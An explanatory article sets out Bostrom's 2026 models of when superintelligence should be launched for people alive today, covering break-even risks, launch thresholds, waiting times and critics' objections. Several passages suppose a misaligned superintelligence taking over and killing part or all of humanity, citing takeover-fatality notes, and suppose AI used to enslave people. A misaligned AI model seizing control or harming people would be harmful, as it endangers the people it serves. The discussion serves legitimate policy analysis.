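# When should superintelligence arrive, judged by the interests of people alive today?

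## The question, its origin and the quantities involved

The optimal timing of superintelligence is a problem in ethics and decision theory about when, if ever, people should deploy superintelligent AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. In models of timing, the term is interchangeable with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

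A badly built superintelligence might kill everyone, and each year of delay gives researchers more time to make it safe. But people would keep dying during the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, a year's delay would deprive those 62 million people of a chance to be saved, though an earlier launch might also have killed them.

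The answer depends largely on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through what they do for particular people, here those alive now. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist. For example, suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that launching it in 150 years carries a 1% risk. The later launch does almost nothing for people alive today, because they will all be dead by then unless there is some other medical revolution. On the impersonal view, the later launch may be much better, because it raises humanity's chance of a long future by 19 percentage points while delaying that future by 150 years. Longtermists, who give great or even dominant weight to effects on the far future, make this impersonal argument. Person-affecting views differ on cases such as children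 born during the delay. Bostrom's 2026 models include everyone now alive and no one else.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom wrote the 2026 paper in response to people who want to halt AI development, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is on course to die within a few decades. He also rejects the comparison of AGI development to Russian roulette, citing an article by Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) and remarks by Russell (2024) as sources of the comparison.

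He instead uses the example of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many more years in better health.

Bostrom objects that the roulette comparison treats declining as safe. Two examples with invented numbers show why this matters. A healthy person with 40 years left who plays one round with a six-chamber revolver loses an average of 6.7 years, a sixth of the total, and gains nothing by surviving. A heart patient with six months left who accepts the same one-in-six risk, for an operation that would give 20 years, goes from half a year to an average of 16.7. Both face the same immediate risk of death, but they differ in how long they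 would live by declining and in what they gain by surviving.

In his account, whether and when the patient should have the operation depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much the patient discounts later years of life, whether a more skilful surgeon may become available, and how much better life would be after a cure. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the models. The more skilful surgeon corresponds to progress in AI safety, which is why the question is when superintelligence should arrive and not only whether it should.

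The comparison to a patient with a failing heart is structurally sound, but it makes the matter look more urgent than Bostrom's own figures do. The patient has months to live, while the average person in his models has 40 years. With that much time left, the case for accepting a large risk has to rest on the size of the gain, which he sets at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A reader who doubts that gain has less reason to accept the risk, however urgent the patient's situation is.

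Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and hands the decision to a utilitarian social planner. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that one can still set out the trade-offs to inform it, whoever ought to choose. That is a fair account of what such a calculation is for, but a heart patient who declines surgery decides only for themselves, whereas a launch would affect some eight billion people, including those who had refused.

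### From 2003 to 2026

Bostrom raised this question more than twenty years ago, though his reasons have since shifted. The last section of his 2003 paper asks whether to hasten or delay superintelligence. The benefits he listed included an indefinite lifespan, through either medicine that reverses ageing or uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. The dangers included a machine whose makers had failed to give it philanthropic goals. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if superintelligence came "with great care, as soon as possible".

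That resembles the 2026 position but rests on different grounds. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would probably have to take the gamble of superintelligence sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could protect people from other extinction threats, such as warfare with advanced nanotechnology. Humanity would have to survive both risks if nanotechnology came first, but might never have to face the nanotechnology risk unaided if superintelligence did. This argument concerns the survival of intelligent life and is fully compatible with an impersonal view. In "Astronomical Waste", also from 2003, he argued on impersonal grounds that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

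The person-affecting argument appears as a separate consideration in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of that chapter, the person-affecting perspective favours speed because people now alive are at risk of dying within the next century and advanced technology may save them. In the same pages he judged faster progress in computer hardware to be bad on balance from the impersonal perspective, so the two views already conflicted. The summary itself adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by some other route, people who hold the person-affecting view should fear extinction again, because they then have long lives to lose.

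Between the book and the 2026 paper, others began to model the trade-off mathematically, mostly from the impersonal perspective. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared the background risk that accumulates while humanity waits with the one-off risk of deploying AGI. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to deploy in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Binder also noted with some concern that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. A given person's yearly chance of dying is far higher than most estimates of humanity's yearly chance of extinction, so waiting is riskier for the individual.

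The 2026 working paper takes up the case Binder had mentioned in passing. It turns the 2014 book's person-affecting argument for speed into a series of models, with formulas in seven appendices, and concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Some readers took it as advocacy, including Olle Häggström, who in *Full Speed Ahead* classed it as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances.

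### What the 2026 paper sets aside

Bostrom narrows the question in two ways. He counts only people alive today, which leaves out future generations, and he keeps only "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish. He sets aside "arcane" ones, which include the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation, the moral status of digital minds, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology and infinite ethics. He thinks these are relevant and important but harder to deal with. Omitting them could matter a great deal, because if digital minds have interests and a world with superintelligence contains very many of them, counting only living humans leaves out most of those affected.

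Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. The forum version opens with a note that other important factors would have to be considered before anyone could say which timeline is best all things considered. When commenters pressed him, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", an image for weighing several moral theories when one is unsure which is true.

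The wording is not always so reserved. One commenter pointed out that the concluding claim, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, comes without any "if". The complaint is fair. In the working paper, it also "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum version this becomes "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better, since the conclusion depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then being ready to pause before full deployment. This advice also holds only for the interests he has counted.

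### The quantities

The models reduce the problem to a few numbers. Each represents the launch as a single moment when someone deploys superintelligence at scale. Bostrom concedes that the real process may be gradual and spread over many deployments, but expects the main considerations to still apply. In the formulas, a successful launch also lowers the death rate immediately, with no delay for new treatments to reach patients.

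| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m0 | Death rate before launch: the yearly probability of dying | 0.025: about 25 in every 1,000 people die in a year |
| m1 | Death rate after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or 0.0007: about 7 in every 10,000 die in a year |
| p0 | Launch risk today: the probability that launching now kills everyone | 0.5: launching now is a coin toss |
| g | Rate of safety progress: the fraction by which launch risk falls in a year of waiting | 10%: a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two |
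| r | The same rate in continuous form, r = −ln(1 − g) | g = 10% gives r = 0.105 |
| ρ | Discount rate: how much less a year of life counts for each year it lies in the future | 3%: a year of life ten years off counts as 0.74 of a year now |
| q0, q1 | Quality of a year of life before and after launch | q0 = 1, q1 = 2: one year after launch is worth two before it |
| γ | Risk aversion over lifespan: how quickly extra years lose value as a life gets longer | 0.26: doubling a life multiplies its value by 1.67, not 2 |
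| σ | Background extinction risk: the yearly probability of extinction from causes that superintelligence would remove | 0.1%: a chance of about 10% over a century |
| p* | Launch threshold: the launch risk at which further waiting stops paying | 18.6%, if m0, m1 and g are as above and years count equally |
| t* | Best delay: the time launch risk takes to fall from p0 to p* | 9.4 years, from a starting risk of 50% |

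A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality. Health economists use QALYs to compare treatments.

The figure for m0 comes from a life expectancy. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference to 40 years of remaining life. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives exactly that average. Imagine 1,000 people who face this rate, and suppose that a newcomer with the same prospects takes the place of each one who dies. Every year the group lives 1,000 years of life between them and suffers 25 deaths, so there are 40 years of life for every death. In symbols, the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−m0·t), and adding up that chance over all future years gives

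∫₀^∞ e^(−m0·t) dt = 1/m0 = 1/0.025 = 40.

For m1, the annual risk of death is about 0.07%, since healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of 0.05% to 0.08% a year. The same rule then gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007). Bostrom considers this conservative because it assumes that superintelligence would do nothing about the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults now.

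Because the model uses a constant death rate, the people in it don't age. Half of them die within 28 years, but about 8% live another century, and anyone who has survived 30 years can still expect 40 more. Real death rates rise steeply with age. Some eight billion people are alive today and 62 million die each year, a rate below 0.8%, so the model counts about three times as many deaths during a short delay as would actually occur.

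Launch risk is the probability that everyone dies. This may be lower than the probability that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone. Where it might kill some people and spare others, he suggests reading launch risk as the expected fraction of the population that dies.

The last two rows of the table are results, which the models compute from the other entries. Suppose launch risk stands at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who waits a year has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime, but then faces a launch risk of 45%, and the chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50% to 53.6%. Waiting pays. If launch risk has already fallen to 10%, another year brings it only to 9%, and the same chance drops from 90% to 88.8%. Somewhere between these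 two cases the gain from waiting equals the loss, and that point is the launch threshold p*. The best delay follows from it:

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0/p*) = (1/0.105) · ln(0.5/0.186) ≈ 9.4 years.

If today's risk is at or below p*, t* is zero and the best choice in the model is to launch at once. The break-even risk, at which launching now and never launching give living people equal expected value, is higher, at about 97% with the same death rates. If the risk is between 18.6% and 97%, launching now is better for people alive today than never launching, but waiting a while is better still.

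## The highest risk worth accepting if the choice is now or never

The break-even risk of 97% comes from the simplest model in Bostrom's paper, in which people either launch superintelligence today or never launch it, and cannot make it safer. Nobody faces exactly this choice, but the model shows how much danger the gain could justify for people alive today if waiting were not an option.

Without a launch, a person lives another 1/m0 years on average. If each year has quality q0, the expected value of the rest of that person's life is q0/m0. With a launch, there is a probability p of immediate death and a probability 1 − p of living another 1/m1 years at quality q1. Launching is better on average if

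(1 − p) · q1/m1 > q0/m0,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. If a year of life is equally good before and after launch, the quality weights cancel, and only the two life expectancies matter. If people can expect 40 more years without launch and 1,400 after a successful one, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. At a launch risk of 90%, people would live an average of 140 more years. At 95% the average is 70 years, which is still better than 40, but at 99% it is 14.

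In this model, whether Bostrom's conclusion holds on "doomer" assumptions depends on how pessimistic they are, though he writes that it holds even on highly pessimistic ones. He describes Yudkowsky and Soares as regarding superintelligence as almost certain doom, and a 99% risk is above the break-even point unless life after launch would also be much better than life now. The model is a stronger reply to people who say that accepting even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would be wildly irresponsible, because a 10% risk leaves an average of 1,260 years of life, about 31 times what people can expect without a launch.

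### What a life expectancy of 1,400 years assumes

The 1,400-year figure is based on a constant death rate of about 0.07% a year, that of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom cites a range of 0.05% to 0.08% for that rate, which would give between 2,000 and 1,250 years. The break-even risk would change little, from 98% at 2,000 years to 96.8% at 1,250.

Few people would live for close to 1,400 years. At a constant 0.07% annual risk of death, about 7% of people die in the first century and half within 970 years, while one in ten lives past 3,200. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that the figure is an average under hypothetical conditions, not a guaranteed lifespan.

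A constant death rate is a demanding assumption. An 85-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 10% chance of dying within the year, so medicine would have to cut that person's death rate about 140-fold and hold it there for centuries. The world would also have to stay safe for that long. If, after a successful launch, there were still a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone, average life expectancy would be about 580 years and the break-even risk would be 93%.

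IBTimes UK reports that in an interview on The a16z Show, Bostrom put this life expectancy at 1,200 to 1,400 years and said it might be "a quite conservative lower bound". But when a commenter on the forum version called 1,400 arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy rises even at high levels of AI risk. Both descriptions can be right, because the number is low for a world that has cured ageing but isn't evidence that a successful launch would produce such a world.

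### If success brings less

Bostrom also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself is hard to treat. The break-even risk then falls to 33%, or to 67% if life is also twice as good. The table below gives his results for 60 and 1,400 years of remaining life and applies his formula to some other outcomes. In every row, people have 40 years left if they never launch.

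| Average life after a successful launch | Break-even risk if life is as good as now | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no life extension) | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

A life expectancy of 200 years, a seventh of Bostrom's figure, still gives a break-even risk of 80%. The exact length matters little beyond a few centuries, but the first few decades matter much more, as the difference between 60 and 100 years shows.

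The columns for better lives need some caution. Health economists normally give a year in full health a weight of 1, so a weight of 2 or 10 is outside the usual scale. According to the top row, someone who expected life to become twice as good but not longer should be indifferent between continuing as now and a coin toss between that better life and immediate death. Bostrom doubts that many people would accept a similar coin toss between death and a doubled lifespan, and his later models allow for this reluctance.

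In each row, the outcome is also certain if the launch succeeds. The break-even risk is lower if a successful launch has only some chance of bringing lives of 1,400 years and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40. With a 10% chance, average life after success is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77%. With a 1% chance, these fall to 54 years and 25%. The break-even risk drops below 50% once the chance is under about 3%. Launching can therefore beat never launching even for someone quite sceptical about radical life extension, unless they think it close to impossible.

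Unequal access has the same effect on the average. If everyone survives the launch but only a tenth of people ever get the treatment, average life expectancy is again 176 years. One commenter on Bostrom's forum post supposed that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Their extra years would raise the average across eight billion people by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be roughly one in 80,000. Bostrom's paper discusses at length how the best date differs between old and young or rich and poor, but in his formulas everyone who survives the launch receives the same long life.

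### If the medicine comes late

In the formulas the death rate drops on the day of launch. Suppose instead that people go on dying at the old rate of 2.5% a year for ten years, until the new therapies reach them. About 22% die in that time. The average life after a successful launch is then

(1 − e^(−0.25)) · 40 + e^(−0.25) · 1,400 ≈ 9 + 1,090 ≈ 1,100 years.

That is a loss of 300 years, but the break-even risk only falls from 97.1% to 96.4%. Even a lag of 40 years leaves an average of 540 years and a break-even risk of about 93%. The break-even risk stays high because any average in the hundreds of years is far above the 40 years it is compared with.

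An old person, though, may well die during a ten-year wait for the therapies. In a rich country, an 85-year-old has about six years left on average and about a one-in-five chance of reaching 95. A successful launch would certainly give this person a long life if the therapies came at once, but only a one-in-five chance of one if they came ten years later. If the launch also carries a 50% risk, the 85-year-old has a 50% chance of dying at launch, a 40% chance of surviving it but dying before the therapies arrive, and a 10% chance of living to receive them. A 20-year-old facing the same launch has a more than 49% chance of receiving them, because hardly anyone dies between 20 and 30.

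Yet the 85-year-old's break-even risk is still about 98% with the lag. A one-in-five chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 280 more years, compared with six without a launch. The break-even risk measures only whether launching is better than never launching, so it can stay almost the same while a person's chance of being saved falls by four-fifths. A lag also changes which deaths an early launch could prevent. If therapies take ten years to arrive, a launch today could save only people who would have lived another ten years anyway.

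The length of the lag is uncertain, and the therapies might not come at all. Bostrom imagines doctors regrowing the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease and treating cancer without the side effects of chemotherapy. He supports this with arguments about what advanced technology could do, citing a 1999 book on nanomedicine by Robert Freitas, his own *Superintelligence* and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. IBTimes UK notes that neither the paper nor the interview presents clinical evidence that people could live so long. In the discussion of his post, Bostrom said technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, though he saw some hope that AI could speed it up even before superintelligence. As of 2026, no treatment has kept any group of people at the death rate of their early twenties as they aged.

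Bostrom discusses delays in medicine only for the period before launch. He thinks AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because many new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach enough people to matter globally. A successful launch wouldn't automatically remove either obstacle. A superintelligence might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need to test it in people, and someone would have to make it and deliver it to eight billion people.

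The length of a trial would depend on who took part. Of 1,000 people aged 85, about 100 would normally die within a year. If a therapy gave them the death rate of 20-year-olds, only about one would, so a one-year trial would be enough to show the difference. Of 1,000 healthy 40-year-olds, perhaps two would normally die in a year, so a trial that compared deaths would need far more people or several decades. No trial of practical length could show that the death rate would stay low for centuries. If the therapies were as powerful as Bostrom assumes, the oldest people might therefore get them after fairly short trials, without knowing the long-term effects. Weaker therapies would take longer to prove and would add fewer years.

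### What 97% does not mean

The 97.1% risk is a break-even point, not a recommendation. At that level, launching adds nothing to average life expectancy, and by far the most likely result is that everyone dies. Just below it, average life expectancy rises only because there is a small chance of an enormous benefit. The model values 1,400 years for one person the same as 40 years for each of 35 people, which many would reject.

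The figure also applies only when the alternative is never launching. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. For people alive today, a delay of two centuries is almost the same as never, so the model applies to proposals like theirs, but not to a pause of five or ten years, which most people would outlive. If the launch threshold is 18.6%, as in the earlier example, launching at a 90% risk would be a serious mistake, even though it would be better than never launching.

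Bostrom made much the same point in reply to a critic. He wrote that the model was meant to show only that, given its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. But the tables in his paper list these figures under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", so the critic's reading was natural.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live longer

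The critic, an anonymous commenter, had noticed footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom lets launch risk stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The commenter thought this small generalisation undid much of the argument.

One possible launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years of life. Another is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% those 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have left now. If launch risk can mean either the probability that everyone dies or the fraction of people who die, both launches are worth accepting under the model. But the second would kill about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live longer, which the commenter expected nearly everyone to find morally reprehensible.

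The commenter then argued that the first deal is worse than the second for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. The survivors of the second deal could have children and carry on much of what people value, whereas the first deal will most likely leave nobody. Anyone who rejects the second deal should therefore reject the first too, unless their motives are purely selfish. To meet objections to the second deal, the commenter offered to choose the survivors at random, so that everyone faced the same risk, and to draw whole clusters of family and friends, so that they would stay together.

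Bostrom denied that he had called such a risk acceptable, and he gave two reasons for treating the deals differently. First, killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. Second, a random draw gives everyone the same chance but leads to radically unequal outcomes. Some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes in themselves, especially when people have done nothing to bring them about.

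Bostrom's first reason works better for a government that declines to ban AI research than for a company that switches on a system it believes has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The government can say that it is allowing progress to continue. The company is doing more than that, and in the model somebody has to switch the system on. His second reason, that the outcomes of the first deal are more equal, has an odd implication. They are more equal because nobody survives if the deal goes wrong, so anyone who prefers it on those grounds has to think it is in some way better for everyone to die than for 3% to live. An egalitarian can accept that, but it won't persuade many other people.

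The commenter conceded overlooking unequal outcomes, but still thought the argument failed. The commenter added that the same objection applies to the later models in which waiting is possible. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's basic waiting model comes when the risk is still 32%. The equivalent deal would kill about 2.6 billion people to give very long lives to the rest.

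Launching raises average life expectancy in both deals, so the objection doesn't refute Bostrom's arithmetic. But it does show that a higher average isn't enough to make an act permissible, even if only people alive today count, since the 97% who die in the second deal are among them. It would also matter whether they had agreed to the risk, which a calculation of averages doesn't take into account.

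### Survivors, and outcomes worse than death

The footnote matters in practice because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. People who expect survivors usually argue that keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, so even slight concern for them could be enough. But a struggle for control could kill billions, and so could rapid industrial growth that ruined the environment people live in. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that large fractions of people would die if misaligned AIs took over, but that extinction seems unlikely. It is presented as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

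If some people would survive misalignment, the tolerable probability of misalignment is higher than the tolerable probability of extinction. Bostrom says the tolerable risk of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100% on his assumptions. For example, if the AI is certain to be misaligned and kills half of humanity, but the other half go on to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy is 700 years, compared with 40 if it is never launched. If survivors live that long, launching a certainly misaligned AI is better than never launching as long as it kills fewer than 97% of people.

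That result holds only if a misaligned AI gives its survivors the same medicine as an aligned one would. If it kills half of humanity and leaves the rest with their ordinary 40 remaining years, the average is 20, so certain misalignment is worse than never launching. The tolerable probability of misalignment is then 98.6%, only slightly above the 97.1% that applies when nobody survives. The survivors would need more than 80 further years on average for the tolerable probability to reach 100% in this example.

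How long survivors live can matter more here than how many there are. Redwood Research suggests that, on typical worldviews, people shouldn't act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 90% of humanity rather than 25%. The now-or-never model gives a similar result if misalignment is certain. If survivors live for 1,400 years, the average is 1,050 years when 25% die and 140 when 90% die, both better than the 40 years expected without superintelligence. If survivors live for only 40 years, the averages fall to 30 and 4, and both are worse than going without it.

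Some outcomes could be worse than death, which lowers the risk worth accepting. A commenter on Bostrom's post argued that he had considered ordinary life, long life and extinction but left out the possibility of large numbers of people living in inescapable servitude. The commenter thought this most likely if powerful people aligned the AI with themselves and used it to rule everyone else permanently. Another replied that forced labour would make no economic sense once machines did everything better, although sadism would remain a possible motive. The first commenter answered that the motive would be social dominance, which had often had ugly results in the past.

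As it stands, the model can't represent a fate worse than death, because Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive, which makes any life after launch better than none. One reader defended the omission by counting such fates among the "arcane" considerations Bostrom had set aside. That is hard to accept, because slavery and torture are familiar, and a technology that could keep a happy person alive for centuries could do the same to a prisoner.

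An outcome worse than death can be given a negative weight. Let w be the probability that a launch leaves everyone in misery for 1,400 years. If each of those years is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the break-even risk of death is 97.1% − 2w, because each percentage point of w removes a point of the good outcome and adds a point of an equally bad one. A 5% chance of misery would lower the break-even risk to 87%. If each year of misery is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, the formula becomes 97.1% − 11w, and the same 5% chance lowers the break-even risk to 42%. At a 10% chance of misery, never launching is better even if the launch carries no risk of death.

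## How long to wait while AI becomes safer

The now-or-never model leaves out what people could gain by waiting. If researchers can make superintelligence safer with more time, the choice might be between launching today at 50% risk, launching in five years at 30% risk, and never launching. The second model in Bostrom's paper, in Appendix A, calculates which launch date gives people alive today the most years of life on average. It counts every year of life equally, regardless of who lives it or when.

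### The value of a launch date

Suppose the launch takes place t years from now. Adding up the chance of still being alive, e^(−m0·s) after s years, from today until the launch gives the average number of years a person lives before it:

(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0.

For a launch ten years away this comes to 8.8 years, because some people die along the way.

To live longer than that, a person must still be alive at launch, which has a probability of e^(−m0·t), and the launch must succeed. Launch risk starts at p0 and falls at the rate r, so after t years it is p(t) = p0·e^(−r·t), and the chance of success is 1 − p(t). Someone who gets through both can expect another 1/m1 years. Multiplying these three quantities gives the average number of years after launch, and the total is

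E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) · (1/m1).

The next table applies this formula to a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. It assumes a life expectancy of 40 years before launch and 1,400 years after a successful one.

| Delay | Chance of being alive at launch | Launch risk | Chance of living to see a successful launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
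| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88% | 29.5% | 62% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 18.6% | 64% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 6.1% | 57% | 813 years |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.3% | 29% | 429 years |
| Never launch | – | – | – | 40 years |

Nearly all the value comes from the years after launch. With a delay of 9.4 years, the years before launch contribute only about eight of the 910. When the value after launch is this large, the best date is close to the one that maximises the chance of living to see a successful launch.

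Average life changes slowly around the best launch date. Launching five years too early shortens it by 46 years (about 5%), and launching five years too late shortens it by 28 years (about 3%). A delay of 28 years is about as good as launching today. In this example, then, the exact date matters less than the formula's precision suggests, and launching too late is better than launching too early by the same amount.

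### The launch threshold

To find the peak, consider what people gain and lose by putting off the launch a little longer. Differentiating E(t), and dropping the factor e^(−m0·t) that all the terms share, gives

1 + r·p(t)/m1 − m0·(1 − p(t))/m1.

The 1 counts the year of waiting, since someone who survives it has lived that year. The next term is the gain in safety. Launch risk falls by r·p(t) per year of waiting, and each percentage point of that fall adds one per cent of a life of 1/m1 years. The last term is the loss from waiting. A person has a yearly chance m0 of dying before the launch, and an immediate launch would have succeeded with probability 1 − p(t), so the yearly chance of missing a long life that an immediate launch would have given is m0(1 − p(t)).

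At a launch risk of 50%, with risk falling by 10% a year, the three terms are 1, 73.8 and 17.5 years of life, so waiting raises average life expectancy at a rate of about 57 years per year of delay. When the risk has fallen to 10%, the terms are 1, 14.8 and 31.5, and further delay lowers life expectancy at a rate of almost 16 years per year. The loss from waiting is now larger because more people would survive the launch, and the gain is smaller because cutting an already small risk by a tenth improves safety only slightly.

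Setting the expression to zero and multiplying by m1 gives m1 + r·p = m0·(1 − p). Solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

As launch risk only ever falls in the model, it crosses the threshold at most once. There is therefore a single best date, which is today if p0 is no higher than p* and otherwise comes after a wait of

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0/p*).

Appendix A gives the launch date directly, without naming the threshold, but the threshold is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on today's risk. Two people who put that risk at 40% and 80%, but agree on everything else, should launch at the same level of risk and disagree only about when AI will reach that level. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the second person should wait 6.6 years longer, which is the time the risk takes to halve. If it falls by 50% a year, the difference is one year.

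The rates of progress in the next table are hypothetical, and the results come from the two formulas above.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 31.8% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years | 21.3 years |
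| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The forum version of Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. This looks like a misprint, since the neighbouring entry for 80% has the same figure and his formula gives 31.4 years.

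When progress is zero, r drops out of the threshold, leaving (m0 − m1)/m0, or 1 − m1/m0. This is the break-even risk of 97.1% from the now-or-never model. The two agree because, if waiting doesn't make the launch safer, the choice is between now and never. Any progress puts the threshold below the break-even risk, and even modest progress lowers it a lot. If safety improves by 10% a year, launching at a 90% risk gives an average of 140 more years of life, while waiting about 15 years for the risk to fall to 18.6% gives nearly 800.

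### Slow progress, fast progress and no launch at all

In the column for a starting risk of 50%, the wait is zero at 1% progress, 9.4 years at 10% and less than two years at 90%. Bostrom notes that very slow and very fast progress both favour an earlier launch.

Faster progress on safety can lengthen the wait by making a safer launch worth waiting for, but it can also shorten the wait by reducing the risk to any given level sooner. The first effect is stronger when progress is slow. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, a year's delay reduces it to 49.5%, but the chance of living to see a successful launch drops from 50% to 49.3% because people die faster than the launch becomes safer. When progress is very fast, further delay soon has little benefit. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to 1% in 20 months. Another year's delay could then remove less than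 one percentage point of launch risk, while people would face a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch.

The longest waits are justified when safety progress is moderate. Bostrom doesn't calculate the maximum wait, but it can be derived from the formula. From a starting risk of 50%, it is 9.6 years, at progress of about 7.6% a year. The maximum is 3.3 years from a starting risk of 20%, 20 years from 80% and 32 years from 95%.

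Bostrom concludes that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is sluggish. That conclusion needs qualifying for a starting risk of 80%, where the best delay exceeds ten years at every rate of progress between about 0.8% and 18% a year. Whether 18% a year counts as sluggish is debatable, but it would cut the risk by more than half in four years. For this starting risk, Bostrom's table gives delays of 14.3 years at 1% progress and 13.8 years at 10%, but it has no row between them, where the best delay peaks at 20 years.

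The model's hardest result to accept is that someone who puts launch risk at 60%, and expects it to fall by only 1% a year, should launch today. The slower the expected progress in safety, the higher the risk at which launching immediately is best. The logic is sound if the rate of progress is fixed, because people alive today would then die waiting for very little improvement. But governments and companies might be able to raise the rate by hiring more safety researchers or giving them more computing power. By the model's formula, with a starting risk of 50%, launching on the best date gives an average of 700 years if progress is 1% a year, 910 if it is 10% and about 1,230 if it is 50%. Those differences are far larger than the 28 or 46 years lost by missing the best date by five years in the earlier example.

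The model rules out a launch altogether only if the risk is above 97.1% and nothing can reduce it, because any steady progress eventually makes a launch worthwhile. Bostrom describes this case a little more loosely, as an extremely high risk combined with "negligible or non-existent" progress. If the risk starts at 99%, progress of 0.1% a year gives a wait of 58 years. By then, 23% of the people alive today would still be living, and the launch would still carry a 93% risk. With progress of 0.01% a year, the wait is about 230 years, and only 0.3% of the people alive today would still be living.

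### When the prize is smaller

All these figures assume that a successful launch brings an average of 1,400 more years. Bostrom considers a gain of only 20 years for the now-or-never choice, but his tables of waiting times keep the longer life. Putting other life expectancies into his formula, with progress still at 10% a year, gives these results:

| Average life after a successful launch | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
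|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 11.5% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 15.3% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

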